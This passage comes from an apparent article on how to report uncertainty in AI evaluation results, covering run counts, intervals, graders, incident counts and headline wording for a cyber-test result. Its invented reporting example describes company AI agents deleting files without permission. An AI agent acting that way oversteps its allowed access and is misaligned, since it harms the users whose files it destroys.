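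The Princeton researchers want the final version to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they use five per task themselves. The draft treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers argue that a single run can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails different ones each time. A company can work around the first kind of failure but not the second. This is a good argument when a report claims that an agent is reliable. For a claim about its average score, adding tasks usually reduces the uncertainty more than adding runs.

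In a second document, AI 800-3, which followed in February, NIST asks evaluators to state whether a score describes the benchmark's own questions or similar questions in general. It also demonstrates a *generalised linear mixed model*, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. With 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. The method relies on more assumptions, so evaluators who use it have more to disclose.

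In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, added advice for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* (2026) says that results should come with "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", but it doesn't settle the dispute about error bars. It is more specific about records, saying that evaluators should keep full logs, along with the model's version, the company that served it, the exact version of the code and all the settings.

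In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the department that hosts the Canadian AI Safety Institute, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right and has an interval from 74% to 89%. The example doesn't state the method, so readers have to infer it. The numbers match a Wilson interval, while the usual normal approximation would give 76% to 90%.

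ISED compares that model with one that scores 87, and suggests that because the intervals overlap, there may be no reason to think the second is better. This is right for 100 questions, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. With the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the difference would be significant and the intervals would still overlap slightly.

### What to state with a score

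A full report of a score fits in a few lines:

- the number of tasks, the number of runs of each, and any groups of related tasks
- the interval, its level (such as 95%) and the method
- what the method resampled (tasks, runs or both)
- the harness, reasoning effort and limits on time or tokens
- the versions of the model and the benchmark, and the date of the test
- the grader, and how many of its verdicts people checked
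- for any comparison, the interval of the difference.

A report should state the number of tasks used to compute the published score, which may be far fewer than the benchmark contains. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one part of a benchmark and keep another part, typically 20 to 30% of the items, for the final test. This prevents them from picking a prompt that happens to suit the test questions, but it makes the interval about twice as wide as it would be with the full benchmark. If 25 of 100 questions are kept for the test, a score near 70% has an interval of roughly ±18 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small benchmark should probably tune on less of it.

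If a language model did the grading, reporting its agreement with people isn't enough. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". He recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of human grades to correct the model's. In its simplest form, if people regrade 25 of 80 answers and the model's marks are 4 points too high on average, the evaluator subtracts 4 points from the overall score. The interval then has to include the uncertainty in that correction, since it comes from only 25 answers.

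Publishing the result for each task would let readers calculate paired differences themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also recommends releasing the models' outputs and the evaluation code, so that others can rescore the answers or run their own statistics. ISED gives two good reasons for withholding some of this. Public questions can end up in the training data of later models, and some transcripts would help people build weapons or break into computers. A numbered list of passes and failures is enough for a paired comparison and usually carries little of either risk.

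### What to state with a count

The official guides cover evaluations and say little about incident counts. This list follows from the ways in which counts go wrong:

- the definition of an incident, and the unit (an event, a post, an organisation)
- the window, with its first and last day
- the exposure, or a statement that nobody knows it
- how incidents come to light and who or what classifies them
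- the date on which someone took the count from the database
- the number of late entries to expect, based on earlier periods.

An invented company could meet all six requirements in a short paragraph: "From 1 to 31 March, we identified 25 cases in which our agents deleted files without permission, through customer reports and our monitoring software. Two employees confirmed each case. The agents worked for 1.2 million hours, so the rate was 21 per million hours (95% interval 13 to 31, if cases were independent). We took this count on 30 April and expect to learn of about three more cases from March."

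An outside observer usually couldn't write the second sentence. Saying that the exposure is unknown still warns readers that the count may have risen only because use increased.

### One result, three headlines

A report can contain every item on these lists and still mislead people with its headline. In AISI's cyber tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version. The interval for the change runs from −12 to +60 points. Here are three ways to report it:

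1. "No change in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to attack networks"
2. "Claude Mythos Preview's success rate at network attacks doubles in a month"
3. "Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, but the true change could be anything from a 12-point fall to a 60-point rise"

The first headline is unsupported, because the data are compatible with a rise of 60 points. An evaluator could write "little or no change" only if the whole interval lay within a margin too small to matter. The second headline describes the 20 attempts correctly, but nearly everyone will read it as a claim about the model. It also extends a result on one simulated network to network attacks in general.

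The third is accurate but too long for most newspapers. "Newer Claude model does better in cyber test, but ten tries are too few to be sure" keeps the main point, and the article can give the range. Phrases such as "no significant difference" and "within error bars" are poor substitutes for the numbers.

### When testing is expensive

Evaluators of AI agents may object that they lack the resources to do all this. One attempt at AISI's network attack can use 100 million tokens, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it is still an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

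The objection applies to the cost of reducing uncertainty, but reporting it takes little extra work. Most items on the two lists are facts that the evaluator already has. An interval takes seconds to calculate from the existing results, even if the model attempted each task only once. The interval may be embarrassingly wide, but that is a reason to report it, because readers would otherwise assume that an expensive test was precise.

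Some ways of reducing uncertainty also require no extra runs. Paired comparisons make the interval for a difference in scores 16 to 45% narrower at the correlations Anthropic found between leading models. Luettgau and colleagues cite the high cost of testing advanced systems as one reason to use hierarchical models, which share information between tasks.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies that idea to the harder problem of estimating how reliable an agent would be over many attempts when the evaluator can run only about five per task. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 95%. It will pass all five trials 77% of the time, and a naive calculation will then put its chance of passing 60 times in a row at 100%, when the true chance is 5%. The paper's method first estimates how success rates are distributed across tasks, so it does not treat five passes out of five as proof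 that the agent always succeeds.

With five trials per task, this reduced the average error in predicting reliability over 60 attempts from 12.9 to 4.8 points on one dataset, from 14.8 to 6.6 on another and from 13.7 to 1.4 on a third. The researchers' 95% intervals also contained the figure from 80 trials per task for all 20 models on all three measures. About 5% of such intervals should miss, so these may be a little too wide, although 60 related checks aren't enough to tell. On two of the datasets, the naive method was more accurate for predicting reliability over as many attempts as the test had included, or fewer.

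Checking a grader by hand and removing sensitive material from transcripts still take skilled people's time. An evaluator with little money could reasonably leave out the transcripts and check only a small sample of grades, as long as it discloses this in the report. A small budget does not justify leaving out the number of attempts.
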